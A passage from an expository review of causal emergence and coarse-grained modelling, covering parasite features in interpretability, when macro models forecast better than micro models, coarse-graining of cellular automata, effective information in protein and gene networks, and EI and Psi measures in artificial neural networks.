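In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They start with a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They then imagine adding a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

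Suppose this neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Another direction controls the verb, which is singular when the value along that direction is below 0 and plural when it is above 0. This value is −0.5 for both subjects. A rotation can create a new coordinate that mixes the neuron and the verb direction equally. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's raises both values by 1. The gender neuron moves to 0, which has no effect, but the verb direction moves to +0.5, so the model now favors "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb's number, although it doesn't in the model's normal operation.

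The researchers call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They found such features in real models by combining a rotation with a linear map on just two dimensions. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the method found a coordinate that appeared to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Nobody would seriously propose that a competent model works this way, so this case does little harm.

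The second case is more troubling because the variable is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that such a model might represent whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which needs a carry, should change the latter's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce such changes reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

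Sutter and colleagues then found that inputs with and without a carry differed along one direction, while moving the activity along a second, perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. The map had joined the two. Removing both directions lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The model can apparently add without the supposed carry variable, but this isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In a comparison case, genuine agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated the inputs could be aligned with the one that controlled the output.

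Interpretability researchers had already argued over a related problem. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work through directions that normally don't affect the output, and called these swaps illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions does not by itself make an interpretation wrong. Sutter and colleagues accept that a direction may be real and even useful elsewhere in the model. They consider a feature a parasite if the map joins two directions that are unrelated in the model.

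A successful swap shows that researchers can control an output through a chosen coordinate, as they can when they steer a model with an activation direction. To show that the network itself uses the variable, they also need evidence from its normal operation, such as a clear loss of accuracy when they remove the coordinate. The map must also fail on an untrained network.

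## When a coarse model predicts better from limited data

A macro model that is lumpable or a faithful causal abstraction matches the micro model's forecasts, but by the data processing inequality it can't predict better than a forecaster who has the true micro model, the exact present state and unlimited computing power. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) points out that if accuracy were the only criterion, the best choice would be to keep the microstate unchanged. Coarser models are attractive because they need less computing and fewer measurements.

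Forecasters seldom have the true micro model, though, and must estimate it from data. A coarse model can then forecast better because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

### Seven states and one average

Suppose macrostate A contains seven microstates, and the system is equally likely to be in any of them. Six have a 0.1 chance of leaving A at the next step, and the seventh has a 0.5 chance. A micro model has an exit probability for each microstate, while the macro model has only their average, (6 × 0.1 + 0.5)/7 ≈ 0.157.

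We can score both models by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who knows the true micro probabilities still has an average loss of 0.5449 bits per prediction, because exits are partly random. Always forecasting 0.157 gives an average loss of 0.6274 bits. Ignoring the differences between the states thus adds about 0.083 bits to the average loss. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, and collecting more data does not remove it.

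The micro model has no such bias, but it has a larger estimation error. According to Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, the best achievable cost of estimating the probabilities of k outcomes from n independent observations is about (k − 1)/(2n) when n is large. That figure is in natural units, so we divide by ln 2 to get bits. Here there are two outcomes, leaving A or staying. With N observations in all, the macro model uses every one to estimate a single number, at a cost of 1/(2N ln 2) bits. The micro model has only about N/7 observations for each state, so its cost is seven times as high. The difference is

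6/(2N ln 2) ≈ 4.3/N bits.

This equals 0.083 bits when N is about 52, so the macro model forecasts better up to roughly 50 observations, after which the micro model does.

That is a large-sample approximation, and 50 observations of seven states is a small sample. Each state has about seven observations, so a state with an exit probability of 0.1 has a 48 per cent chance of showing no exits. If it shows none, a forecaster who relies on raw frequencies will call an exit from that state impossible, and the first exit will bring an infinite loss. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) discusses this fault and Laplace's classic remedy, which is to add one to the count of every outcome. Seven observations without an exit then give an estimated exit probability of 1/9 instead of 0.

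If both models use Laplace's rule and every state has the same number of observations, we can calculate the expected losses without the approximation:

| Observations per state | Total observations | Macro model, extra bits | Micro model, extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 49 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The extra bits are relative to a forecaster who knows the true micro probabilities. With this rule the micro model starts to predict better at about 30 observations, so the crossover depends on the estimation method. But the micro model always predicts better eventually, because its estimation error shrinks towards zero while the macro model's bias stays at 0.083 bits.

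An intermediate model puts the exceptional state in a group of its own. It has two numbers to estimate and no bias, and by the rough formula it would overtake the macro model after about nine observations. However, the forecaster would have to know in advance which state was exceptional.

The data needed to estimate a full transition matrix grows much faster with added detail, because the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states. Han and colleagues prove that, for a chain with k ≥ 3 states and n observations, the worst-case error in estimating the next state's probabilities grows in proportion to (k²/n) log(n/k²). The logarithm disappears if the chain moves around its states quickly enough. In a slow chain, successive observations largely repeat one another, so a long record may contain little new information.

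### Finding the best number of states

*Variational cross-validation of slow dynamical modes in molecular kinetics* (2014) shows the trade-off in simulations. In one example, a particle jitters along a line and occasionally crosses between two low-energy regions. The data came from ten runs with about 94 crossings in total. The researchers divided the line into equal intervals, treated each as a state, and fitted Markov chains with different numbers of states. They scored how well each chain captured the slow movements, both on the data used to fit it and on held-back data.

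The score on the fitting data kept rising as the intervals got smaller. With more than 200 states it exceeded the score of the true process, which would be impossible with unlimited data, so the models were fitting noise. The score on the held-back data peaked at 61 states and then fell, so the best model was much coarser than the data allowed but much finer than a two-state description of the particle's two regions. In simulations of a small peptide, the best method did well with 50 to 200 states. More data would normally make a finer model best.

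### When the mix of states changes

The seven-state calculation assumes that the mix of states will stay the same as in the data. Suppose the exceptional state's share of A rises from 1/7 to 1/2, while every state keeps its own exit probability. The true exit rate becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, nearly twice the macro forecast, and the macro model's extra loss rises from 0.083 to 0.24 bits. More data from the old conditions would only make the estimate of 0.157 more precise. The micro probabilities are still correct, but to use them the forecaster needs a good estimate for the exceptional state, which supplied only a seventh of the data.

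An optimiser can produce such a change without altering the system. If it draws five of A's states at random and keeps the one most likely to exit, it selects the exceptional state 54 per cent of the time. An adversary who can choose the state directly selects it every time and gets an exit rate of 0.5.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 always makes a system fail and the others never do. The average failure rate, 0.01 per cent, is exactly right for random inputs, and ignoring which input causes the failure raises average log loss by only 0.0015 bits per prediction. Someone who tests 1,000 random inputs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. But an adversary who finds the bad input can make the system fail every time. The average may be enough to forecast ordinary use, but protecting against an adversary requires deliberately searching for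 exceptions. The same difficulty arises in forecasting rare behaviour in language models.

A coarse model can also do better in new conditions if the states it merges call for the same response. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves around an infinite grid and learns only whether each move brought it closer to a goal. It trains from positions within three steps of the goal and is tested from positions farther away. An agent that memorised the best move for each position would have no data on the new ones. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough at any distance.

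Mustakim and Lehnert prove a limit on how much an agent can lose in the new task. Part of the limit comes from treating different situations as equivalent, and part from estimation error, which falls when there are fewer abstract states. In the grid example, changing the mix of positions does little harm because the same move is right throughout each group, whereas the group in the seven-state example contains a state with different consequences.

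### Predicting automata without every step

Coarse models can also reduce computation when the rules and the starting state are known exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Stephen Wolfram had suggested that many of the complex ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their state after a million steps much faster than running every step.

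Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and assigned each possible block pattern a coarse colour. They then looked for a rule for the coarse colours that gave exactly the same result whether they ran the original automaton for N steps and then grouped the cells, or grouped the cells first and then ran the coarse rule for one step. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of reducing the patterns to two colours, of which there are 65,534 for four cells. In a separate search, they merged as few patterns as possible. They found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 automata. They don't know whether the other 16 have no such rule or whether the search needed more computing power.

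One of the successes is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells in threes and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from the edges. A block is black after t coarse steps exactly when the 2t + 1 blocks centred on it were all black at the start, so we can predict its state without computing the steps in between. A small change in the discarded detail can spread without limit among the cells, but it never affects the forecast for the blocks.

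The forecast is modest, though. If each cell starts black or white at random, one block in eight is black, and after a single coarse step only one in 512 is. Some other coarse rules are trivial. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but in one coarse version of it every block is white after one step, because a block counts as black only if it contains a pattern that rule 110 never produces. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, includes a more useful case, a simple traffic model called rule 184. Grouping its cells in pairs gives three coarse colours, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

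The longer paper also argues, from experiments with randomly generated automata, that almost every automaton has some coarse rule if the blocks are large enough. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), however, argues that most sequences of data have no concise macro model and that no general algorithm can find the shortest one when it exists. It treats these automata as favourable exceptions. The two positions are compatible because a valid coarse rule may be trivial or almost as complicated as the original. For instance, with blocks of six cells, one valid coarse version of rule 110 uses 63 colours for 64 patterns.

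### When few parameters matter

Merging states is not the only way to reduce the number of quantities a forecaster must estimate. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, describe models with many parameters in which only a few combinations of them affect the observations people make. To find those combinations, they use the Fisher information matrix,

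gᵢⱼ = −Σ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ,

where P(x) is the probability of observation x, the θs are the parameters, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the predictions. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue indicates how sensitive the predictions are to that combination. If one eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than another, estimating its combination takes about ten billion times as much data.

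One of their models has particles hopping along a line. Its seven parameters are the probabilities of staying put or moving to one of the six nearest sites. After one step, the particles' positions reveal all seven equally well. After several steps, the eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude, and the observations depend mainly on how fast particles appear or disappear, drift, and spread out.

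Two rules for a hopping particle show why. At each step, the first rule picks a move of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 sites, and the second picks from −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3, with every allowed move equally likely. A few single steps are enough to tell the rules apart, because only the first produces moves of two sites. But both have an average move of 0 and a variance of 4, so after 100 steps they give almost the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites. Forecasting that curve requires only the average and variance of the moves, so leaving out the other details reduces estimation error and adds very little bias.

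Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of magnetism with 13 parameters. They simulated it on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical point, where the material is on the verge of becoming magnetic, and observed fewer and fewer sites. Two combinations of parameters, which correspond to temperature and the external magnetic field, stayed important while the influence of the others shrank. In both models the hierarchy appears only when the observations are coarse, so predicting a particle's next hop still requires all seven probabilities.

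*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) applies the same distinction to neural networks. It uses Psi to measure how much a network compresses its states. A network compresses its parameters if versions with different underlying settings learn the same representation.

### Noise in the starting state

Forecasters also make errors when they measure the present state. In the seven-state example, suppose the forecaster knows all the exit probabilities, but some readings of the present state are picked at random from the seven states. If the forecaster treats every reading as correct, the micro model does worse than the macro average once about 46 per cent of the readings are wrong. A forecaster who knows the error rate can move each forecast towards the average by the right amount, and will then never do worse than the macro model. Measurement error therefore gives the macro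 model an advantage only when the forecaster can't correct for it or lacks the resources to.

The correction is especially expensive in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. *Predictability in the large* relates the time for which a forecast stays useful to the size of the initial error δ and the largest acceptable error Δ. The usual estimate is

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues, in *Macroscopic chaos in globally coupled maps*, give a rate of about 10¹¹ per second for the molecules of a fluid, but only 0.1 to 1 per second for its large-scale flow when that flow is chaotic. Measuring the molecules a million times more accurately would therefore extend a forecast of their motion by about 0.14 billionths of a second. The same improvement for the flow would add between 14 seconds and a little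 over two minutes.

Averages can be stable even when every part is chaotic. Ahmad and Tanzi (2026), in *Observable Lyapunov Exponents for Globally Coupled Maps in the Mean-Field Limit*, prove this for infinitely large populations of units that each follow a chaotic rule and influence one another weakly. If two copies of the population start with slightly different states, the differences between individual units grow, but near a steady state, the difference between the two population averages shrinks. In a finite population of N units, as Cencini and colleagues explain, the average still fluctuates randomly by about 1/√N.

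When measurements are noisy, macro forecasts thus have the greatest advantage if errors in the macro variable grow slowly and the variable contains enough information to predict its own future. The second condition is easy to misjudge. Cencini and colleagues simulated a population whose average varied chaotically, and plotted each value of the average against the one before. The points seemed to lie on a single curve, as if the average alone determined its next value. But in a model based on that curve, errors would shrink, whereas in a chaotic system they should grow. A closer look showed fine structure within the curve, so the forecast needed at least one more macro variable, such as the spread of the units around their average.

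## Measurements in biological networks

Calculating Hoel's scores requires a transition matrix, and biologists rarely have one for a living system. They more often have a wiring diagram that shows which proteins bind to each other or which brain regions connect. *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks* (Klein and Hoel, 2020) calculates effective information (EI) from such diagrams by modeling a random walk along their connections.

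### A random walker on a wiring diagram

The imaginary walker moves from node to node, each time picking one of the present node's links. If a protein has four partners and the data don't show which it prefers, the walker moves to each with probability 1/4. Nodes take the place of states, and dropping the walker on a node takes the place of an intervention. Let Wᵢ be the list of probabilities for the next step from node i, and W̄ the average of these lists over all N nodes. The formula has the same form as for states:

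EI = H(W̄) − (1/N) Σ H(Wᵢ).

Effectiveness is again EI divided by log₂ N.

In a network where one hub links to four spokes, a walker on a spoke always moves to the hub. A walker on the hub picks one of the four spokes at random, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty over the five nodes is 0.4 bits. If the walker starts on each node equally often, its next step ends at the hub 80 per cent of the time and at each spoke 5 per cent of the time, a distribution with 1.12 bits of entropy. EI is the difference between the two, 0.72 bits out of a possible 2.32. If we merge the four spokes into one macro node, the walker alternates between two nodes with certainty, and EI rises to 1 bit.

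Aaronson's objection to resetting the weights applies here too. Four of the five starting points are spokes, and if the merged node keeps their combined weight of four fifths, the two-node network also has 0.72 bits. Without intervention, a random walker spends half its time on the hub, and both networks have 1 bit if the starting points are weighted to match.

The merged network also has to behave like the original. For real networks, Klein and Hoel give each macro node the average of its members' links, weighted by how often the walker visits each member in the long run. They reject a macro node only if walkers on the two networks still have different distributions after 500 steps. This is a weak check, because in most networks the walkers have reached their long-run distribution by then, and the weighting guarantees that the merged network has the same one. Grouping states 1 and 3 in the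 three-state chain would pass, although it gives wrong forecasts over a few steps.

### Random, scale-free and real networks

In a random network, any two nodes share a link with the same probability p. Klein and Hoel show that its EI levels off at −log₂ p as the network grows. Each node has about pN links, so the walker's choice of link has log₂(pN) bits of uncertainty. Its next position, averaged over all starting points, has log₂ N bits. EI is the difference between the two, which doesn't depend on N, so adding nodes doesn't increase it. Merging nodes also barely raises EI, except in very sparse networks that are still in separate pieces.

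They then grew networks one node at a time. The probability that a new link attached to an existing node was proportional to kᵅ, where k is the number of links that node already had. When α is 0, every node is equally likely to receive a new link. When α is 1, the result is a scale-free network, and above 1 the network increasingly resembles a hub with spokes. To look for macro nodes, they merged nearby nodes in pairs and kept each merger that raised EI. They found no informative higher scale when α was below 1, and the largest gains when it was between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, nearly all the nodes merged into one.

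The gains depend heavily on uneven group sizes. Klein and Hoel simulated networks made of two clusters and found that the gain was most likely when one was larger than the other. Two separate cliques, meaning groups in which every node links to every other, show the effect clearly:

| Network | EI before merging | EI after merging | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
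| Hub with 4 spokes | 0.72 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Hub with 199 spokes | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Cliques of 90 and 10 nodes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Cliques of 50 and 50 nodes | 1.03 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |

Klein and Hoel measured the effectiveness of 84 real networks of up to 40,000 nodes, taken from two public databases. The biological networks were protein and metabolic networks, food webs and maps of animal brains. The technological ones included power grids, roads, air routes and parts of the internet. Biological networks had the lowest average effectiveness and technological networks the highest, with social and informational networks in between.

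Low effectiveness leaves more room for EI to rise, so they next compared how much it rose when they merged nodes. Most of the networks were too large to search completely, so they searched connected samples of 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes, with 20 samples of each size from each network. Biological samples gained significantly more EI than technological ones, and the gap widened as the samples grew. The paper gives the averages only in a chart. Its abstract describes informative higher scales as common in all four kinds of network, but this comparison covers only two and leaves out social networks.

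Part of the difference in effectiveness may come from the number of links. A random network of 1,000 nodes has an effectiveness of about 0.67 if each node has 10 links on average, and about 0.33 if each has 100. Klein and Hoel suggest that engineers tend to build sparse networks for efficiency. Density can't explain the gain from merging, since dense random networks show no such gain, but it makes effectiveness a poor guide to whether a network is biologically "noisy".

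Klein and Hoel also accept that EI describes causes only when the links represent real interactions or transitions. Otherwise it is a property of hypothetical walkers. Their collection includes a word-association network and a network of friendships between students, and it is hard to say what a walker would represent in either.

### Protein networks across species

A protein interactome is a map of the physical interactions between an organism's proteins. *Evolution and emergence* (Klein, Hoel and colleagues, 2021) analysed the interactomes of 1,840 species: 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea and 190 eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants). The data, about 8.8 million interactions, came from *Evolution of resilience in protein interactomes across the tree of life* (Zitnik, Sosič and colleagues, 2019), which had used them to study how well interactomes withstand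 the loss of proteins.

Average effectiveness was 0.77 in bacteria and 0.72 in eukaryotes. Klein and colleagues found macro nodes with a faster clustering method from *Finding the right scale of a network* (2019), and divided each gain in EI by log₂ of the network's size. Eukaryotes gained more than bacteria. Among the most studied species, the gain had a correlation of 0.46 with the amount of genetic change since the root of the tree of life, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in gain between species.

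Klein and colleagues interpret species with more genetic change as later in evolution, and conclude that informative macroscales emerged over time. But every living species has had equally long to evolve since their common ancestor. The amount of genetic change also largely separates bacteria from eukaryotes, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between those two groups. The tests also count each species as an independent data point, although related species share much inherited machinery.

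The paper's main control compared each interactome with random networks that had the same number of nodes and links and roughly the same number of links per node. These gained at most 3 per cent as much EI as the original. This is good evidence that the gain depends on how the links are arranged. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is biological, because biologists choose which proteins to test together and which methods to use, and shuffling the links also removes any pattern those choices produced. Fernandes, Annibale and colleagues (2010), in *Protein Networks Reveal Detection Bias and Species Consistency*, had already measured biases that experimental methods introduce into such networks. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that missing interactions could distort the figures for eukaryotes.

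The method assumes that a protein binds to each of its partners with equal probability, but the real probabilities depend on factors such as how much of each protein the cell contains. A protein with four equally likely partners contributes 2 bits of uncertainty. If it binds to one of them 90 per cent of the time and to the others 5, 2.5 and 2.5 per cent of the time, it contributes only 0.62 bits, even though the wiring diagram is the same. Klein and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by giving links random unequal weights in 50 bacterial and 50 eukaryotic interactomes. The change affected both groups similarly, which makes it less likely that equal weights created the difference between them. But the test assumes that real binding probabilities are uneven in the same way in both groups, and nobody has the data to check this.

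Klein and colleagues suggest that evolution could favour a noisy microscale because noise and overlap protect a cell when a protein fails, while reliable relations between groups of proteins keep it working. To test this, they removed proteins from the network at random and measured how much it fragmented. Resilience averaged 0.54 for proteins inside macro nodes and 0.33 for those outside. The result fits the idea, but the researchers calculated both the macro nodes and the resilience from the same network diagram, so it shows only that two features of the wiring are correlated. They also note that proteins can accumulate interactions by chance, which could explain the noise even if it doesn't benefit the cell.

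These results do not show that the macro network predicts better. To test that, researchers would have to set aside data on a behaviour that was not used to build the network, such as which proteins the cell cannot survive without. They would then predict it from the full interactome and from the merged one, using the same training data, and compare the errors. Klein and colleagues did not run this test. Their design can only show whether a score varies with a biological property, and their evidence that it does is fairly strong.

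### Gene networks before and after conditioning

Some biological models specify how a system changes from one state to the next, so researchers don't have to assume a random walker. *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems* uses a model of the genes that regulate one another in yeast. As in Hoel's original theory, each of the model's 1,764 nodes represents a state of the gene network, and the links represent transitions between states. Grouping the states to maximise EI produced a much smaller description, though the result depends on the accuracy of the gene model.

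In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) compared models of this general kind before and after training and found that associative conditioning increased their causal emergence. In this procedure, which Pavlov used on dogs, an experimenter repeatedly pairs a stimulus that triggers a response with one that doesn't, until the second stimulus triggers the response on its own. In a gene network, the stimuli and the response are changes in the activity of chosen genes.

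Comparing each model before and after conditioning avoids some of the problems of comparing species, because differences in how thoroughly biologists have studied an organism can't produce the change. The comparison requires a score that responds to activity, since Klein and Hoel's version of EI would stay the same if conditioning altered the levels of gene products but not the wiring. The subjects are computer models, so the finding applies to living cells only as far as the models represent them accurately. A higher score after conditioning also doesn't show that a macro variable predicts the trained response better than the activity of the individual genes does.

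### Brain recordings

Brain researchers can record activity directly and mostly use measures of synergy. In a macaque test, Rosas and colleagues linked a synergy score to the animal's movements, but the test reveals little about differences between brains.

In 2023, Andrea Luppi and colleagues applied integrated information decomposition to functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They found less emergence in chronically unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries than in healthy volunteers. This links emergence to a clinically important condition, but severe injury also damages the connections between brain regions, and the researchers used modelling to attribute the lower emergence to that damage. The emergence score may therefore track the injury more closely than the loss of consciousness. To show that the score is useful for prediction, researchers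 would have to use it to forecast something new about each patient, such as recovery, more accurately than they could from the activity of the separate regions.

### Different scores for the same network

*An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists three ways to quantify causal emergence, based on EI, information decomposition and dynamical independence. The biological studies use the first two. Comolatti and Hoel found that the measures of causation they tested agreed, with larger gains when the microscale was noisier and more degenerate. But they applied all of them to the same model system with known transition probabilities, and the agreement doesn't extend to every score in use.

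Measures of causal emergence can disagree even on a network of two equal cliques. Merging each clique of 50 nodes into a macro node lowers EI slightly, so there is no causal emergence by Klein and Hoel's measure, but CP, which here equals effectiveness, rises from 0.15 to 1. Psi and EI also disagree about the two parity switches. Results for networks grown with different values of α seem to differ too, since Klein and Hoel found no gain in EI for scale-free networks, while Jansma and Hoel's emergent complexity peaks close to them.

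The findings of higher EI gain in eukaryotes and lower synergy in unresponsive patients concern different quantities, so neither is evidence for the other.

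## Measurements and experiments in artificial neural networks

Biologists have to infer much of what happens inside a cell, but researchers can read every weight and activation of an artificial network. They can also see that one common source of causal emergence is missing. A trained network's forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output, is deterministic apart from small rounding differences. Each state of one layer has a single successor in the next, so every H(Eᵢ) in the formula for effective information (EI) is 0, which leaves

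EI = H(Ē).

Grouping has no noise to remove, so any gain in effective information (EI) must come from degeneracy, from random choices after the forward pass, or from the inputs the experimenter assumes.

Degeneracy is common because networks discard information. Many contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input to a ReLU is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 4. Four of the eight inputs give an output of 0, and the other four give 1, 2, 3 and 4. The EI is 2 bits out of a possible 3. Grouping the four inputs that give 0 leaves five states, each with its own output, and raises the EI to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But this gain depends on the assumed inputs. If the unit receives only positive inputs in practice, each input already has its own output, so grouping doesn't raise the EI.

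Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities the network computes. A model might answer the same question with "yes", "yeah" or "sure", and grouping these answers removes some of the noise. However, the network computes the probabilities without noise, so the randomness disappears if the system always picks the most probable token.

### Effective information during training

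In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) made an early attempt to track effective information (EI) as networks learn. They set all the units in one layer to independent random values and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next. The result doesn't depend on any particular data set, so they hoped it would help explain why networks generalise, or perform well on inputs that were not in their training data.

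Activations vary continuously, so they have no natural list of states to set equally often, as effective information (EI) requires. Marrow and colleagues divided each unit's range into bins, and the number of bins affects the EI. A unit that passes on its input unchanged has an EI of 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64. The researchers found that their curves kept the same shape whatever the number of bins, so EI values can be compared if that number stays fixed.

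For these networks they replaced determinism with sensitivity, which is the total EI of all the connections when each is tested alone. Degeneracy is the information that the layer loses because its connections overlap:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy.

The connection with the largest weight does not always have the strongest causal effect. For a unit with an S-shaped (sigmoid) response, the effective information (EI) of a single connection peaks at a weight of about 2.72. A much larger weight pushes the unit to one end of its range for most inputs, so changing the input has little effect on the output.

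The networks were tiny. One sorted iris flowers into three species from four measurements, and another recognised the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in images of 5 by 5 pixels. Effective information (EI) changed most while the error was falling fastest. The digit network had the harder task, and its layers came to differ more in sensitivity and degeneracy than those of the iris network. Marrow and colleagues suggest that such differences help a network to generalise.

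Their results give little reason to use EI to predict generalisation, though. Late in training, performance on new examples diverged from that on the training examples, but EI stayed roughly flat in every layer. The study measured EI only between individual layers of units and did not look for a macroscale with a higher score. Each measurement took ten million random samples even in these networks, and the researchers warn that wider layers may need many more.

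### Macro variables that networks learn from data

Other researchers train neural networks to find macro variables, mostly in data from other systems such as epidemics, flocks and brains. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), the Neural Information Squeezer was the first method to learn both a coarse-graining and its macro dynamics from data. Its developers proved that, as training converges, successive macrostates share about as much information with each other as successive microstates in the data do, so the compression loses little predictive information.

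That method minimises prediction error. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, added EI to the objective. In their version, NIS+, a network φ compresses the microstate x, a second network f predicts the next macrostate, and a third, φ†, expands the prediction back into a microstate. Training aims to

maximise EI(f), subject to ‖φ†(f(φ(xₜ))) − xₜ₊₁‖ < ε.

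Without the limit on error, ε, the search could settle on a trivial macro variable that has very reliable dynamics but reveals little about the system.

One test used noisy duplicate readings of the shares of healthy and infected people in a simulated epidemic. The researchers trained NIS+ only on cases in which more than a third of the population was healthy, then tested it on the full range. It forecast ten steps ahead more accurately than the earlier version and several standard networks. It also beat the earlier version on simulated birds that started outside the area used in training.

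These results suggest that training for high EI can improve predictions in new conditions, but they don't show that stronger causation is the reason. The method gives rare macrostates more weight in training to imitate equal interventions on every macrostate. That would improve forecasts in conditions with little training data even if EI didn't measure causation. The design of the network also mattered, since standard networks trained with the same techniques were less accurate than NIS+.

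A test on brain scans shows the difference between EI and predictive accuracy more clearly. Yang and colleagues used scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, 800 for training and 30 for testing, and condensed the activity of 100 brain regions into different numbers of macro variables. On the test group, forecasts were best with one variable or with 27, and errors grew more slowly with 27. But the gain in EI was highest with one variable and negative with 27. The researchers prefer the single variable and suggest that the good forecasts with 27 came from overfitting. That is hard to accept, because overfitting normally worsens forecasts for people outside the training data. A simpler explanation is that the description with the largest EI gain did not give the best forecasts. Their EI score is also an average over the macro variables, so it can rise when a description drops the ones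 that are hard to predict.

Another approach is to maximise Psi, the information a macro variable provides about its own future minus the information the parts separately provide about that future. Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas presented an early version at a 2023 workshop in *Learning Causally Emergent Representations*. McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024) tested a fuller version in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, using strings of bits with two persistent features, the parity of all the bits except the last and the last bit itself. Each feature stayed the same from one step to the next with probability 0.99, so each carried 0.92 bits of information about its own future. Parity therefore has a Psi of 0.92, while the last bit has a Psi of 0 because it is one of the parts.

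The network that maximised Psi found the parity, while a network trained only to predict found the last bit and missed the parity. An ideal learner would have found both and gained 1.84 bits. Maximising Psi added no information to the data but led the network to a pattern that ordinary training had missed. When McSharry and colleagues trained a second network to find a variable independent of the first, it found the parity of the whole string, which they had not deliberately built in.

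Another test used a glider in the Game of Life, a small pattern that moves diagonally as it cycles through four shapes. A decoder could identify the glider's current shape 53 per cent of the time from the variable learned by maximising Psi, compared with 35 per cent from a variable learned by prediction alone and 25 per cent by guessing.

The choice between the two objectives matters because they can give conflicting results for the same macro variables. For the simulated birds, Yang and colleagues found a gain in EI but strongly negative values of Psi.

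### A network with a bottleneck

In July 2026, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) linked Psi directly to generalisation. The study used a recurrent network, in which the activity at each step depends on the previous activity and the new input. The network's 500 units had fixed random connections. Training changed only a narrow bottleneck layer, which condensed the units' activity, and a simple readout, which predicted the next input from the bottleneck.

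Each input consisted of ten signals, each a random mixture of three hidden quantities from a dynamical system. The researchers trained the network on three systems, including the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. They then tested it on new mixtures from those systems and on three new systems. Without the bottleneck, the network learned the training data but failed both tests. With the bottleneck, it passed both, and it did best when the bottleneck had ten units, the same as the number of signals. This is good evidence that compression helped in this design, but it doesn't show that every network needs a bottleneck to generalise.

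To calculate Psi, the researchers reduced the bottleneck's activity to three numbers, which served as the macro variable, and treated the 500 units as the parts. Over 100 epochs (training passes), the prediction error kept falling, while Psi fell and then rose. Psi ended higher on harder tasks. The researchers connect the turning point with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only later learns to generalise.

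They also compared the two terms of Psi with prediction error across their trained networks. Error was lower when the macro variable predicted its own future well. Among networks equal in this respect, error was lower when the individual units predicted the macro variable poorly. Both relations link a higher Psi to lower error. But when the comparison did not adjust for how well the macro variable predicted itself, the second relation reversed, and error was lower when the units predicted the macro variable well. The analysis also pooled the training systems with the new ones, so it is weaker evidence about generalisation than a forecast of errors on new systems alone would be.

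### Invariance before structure

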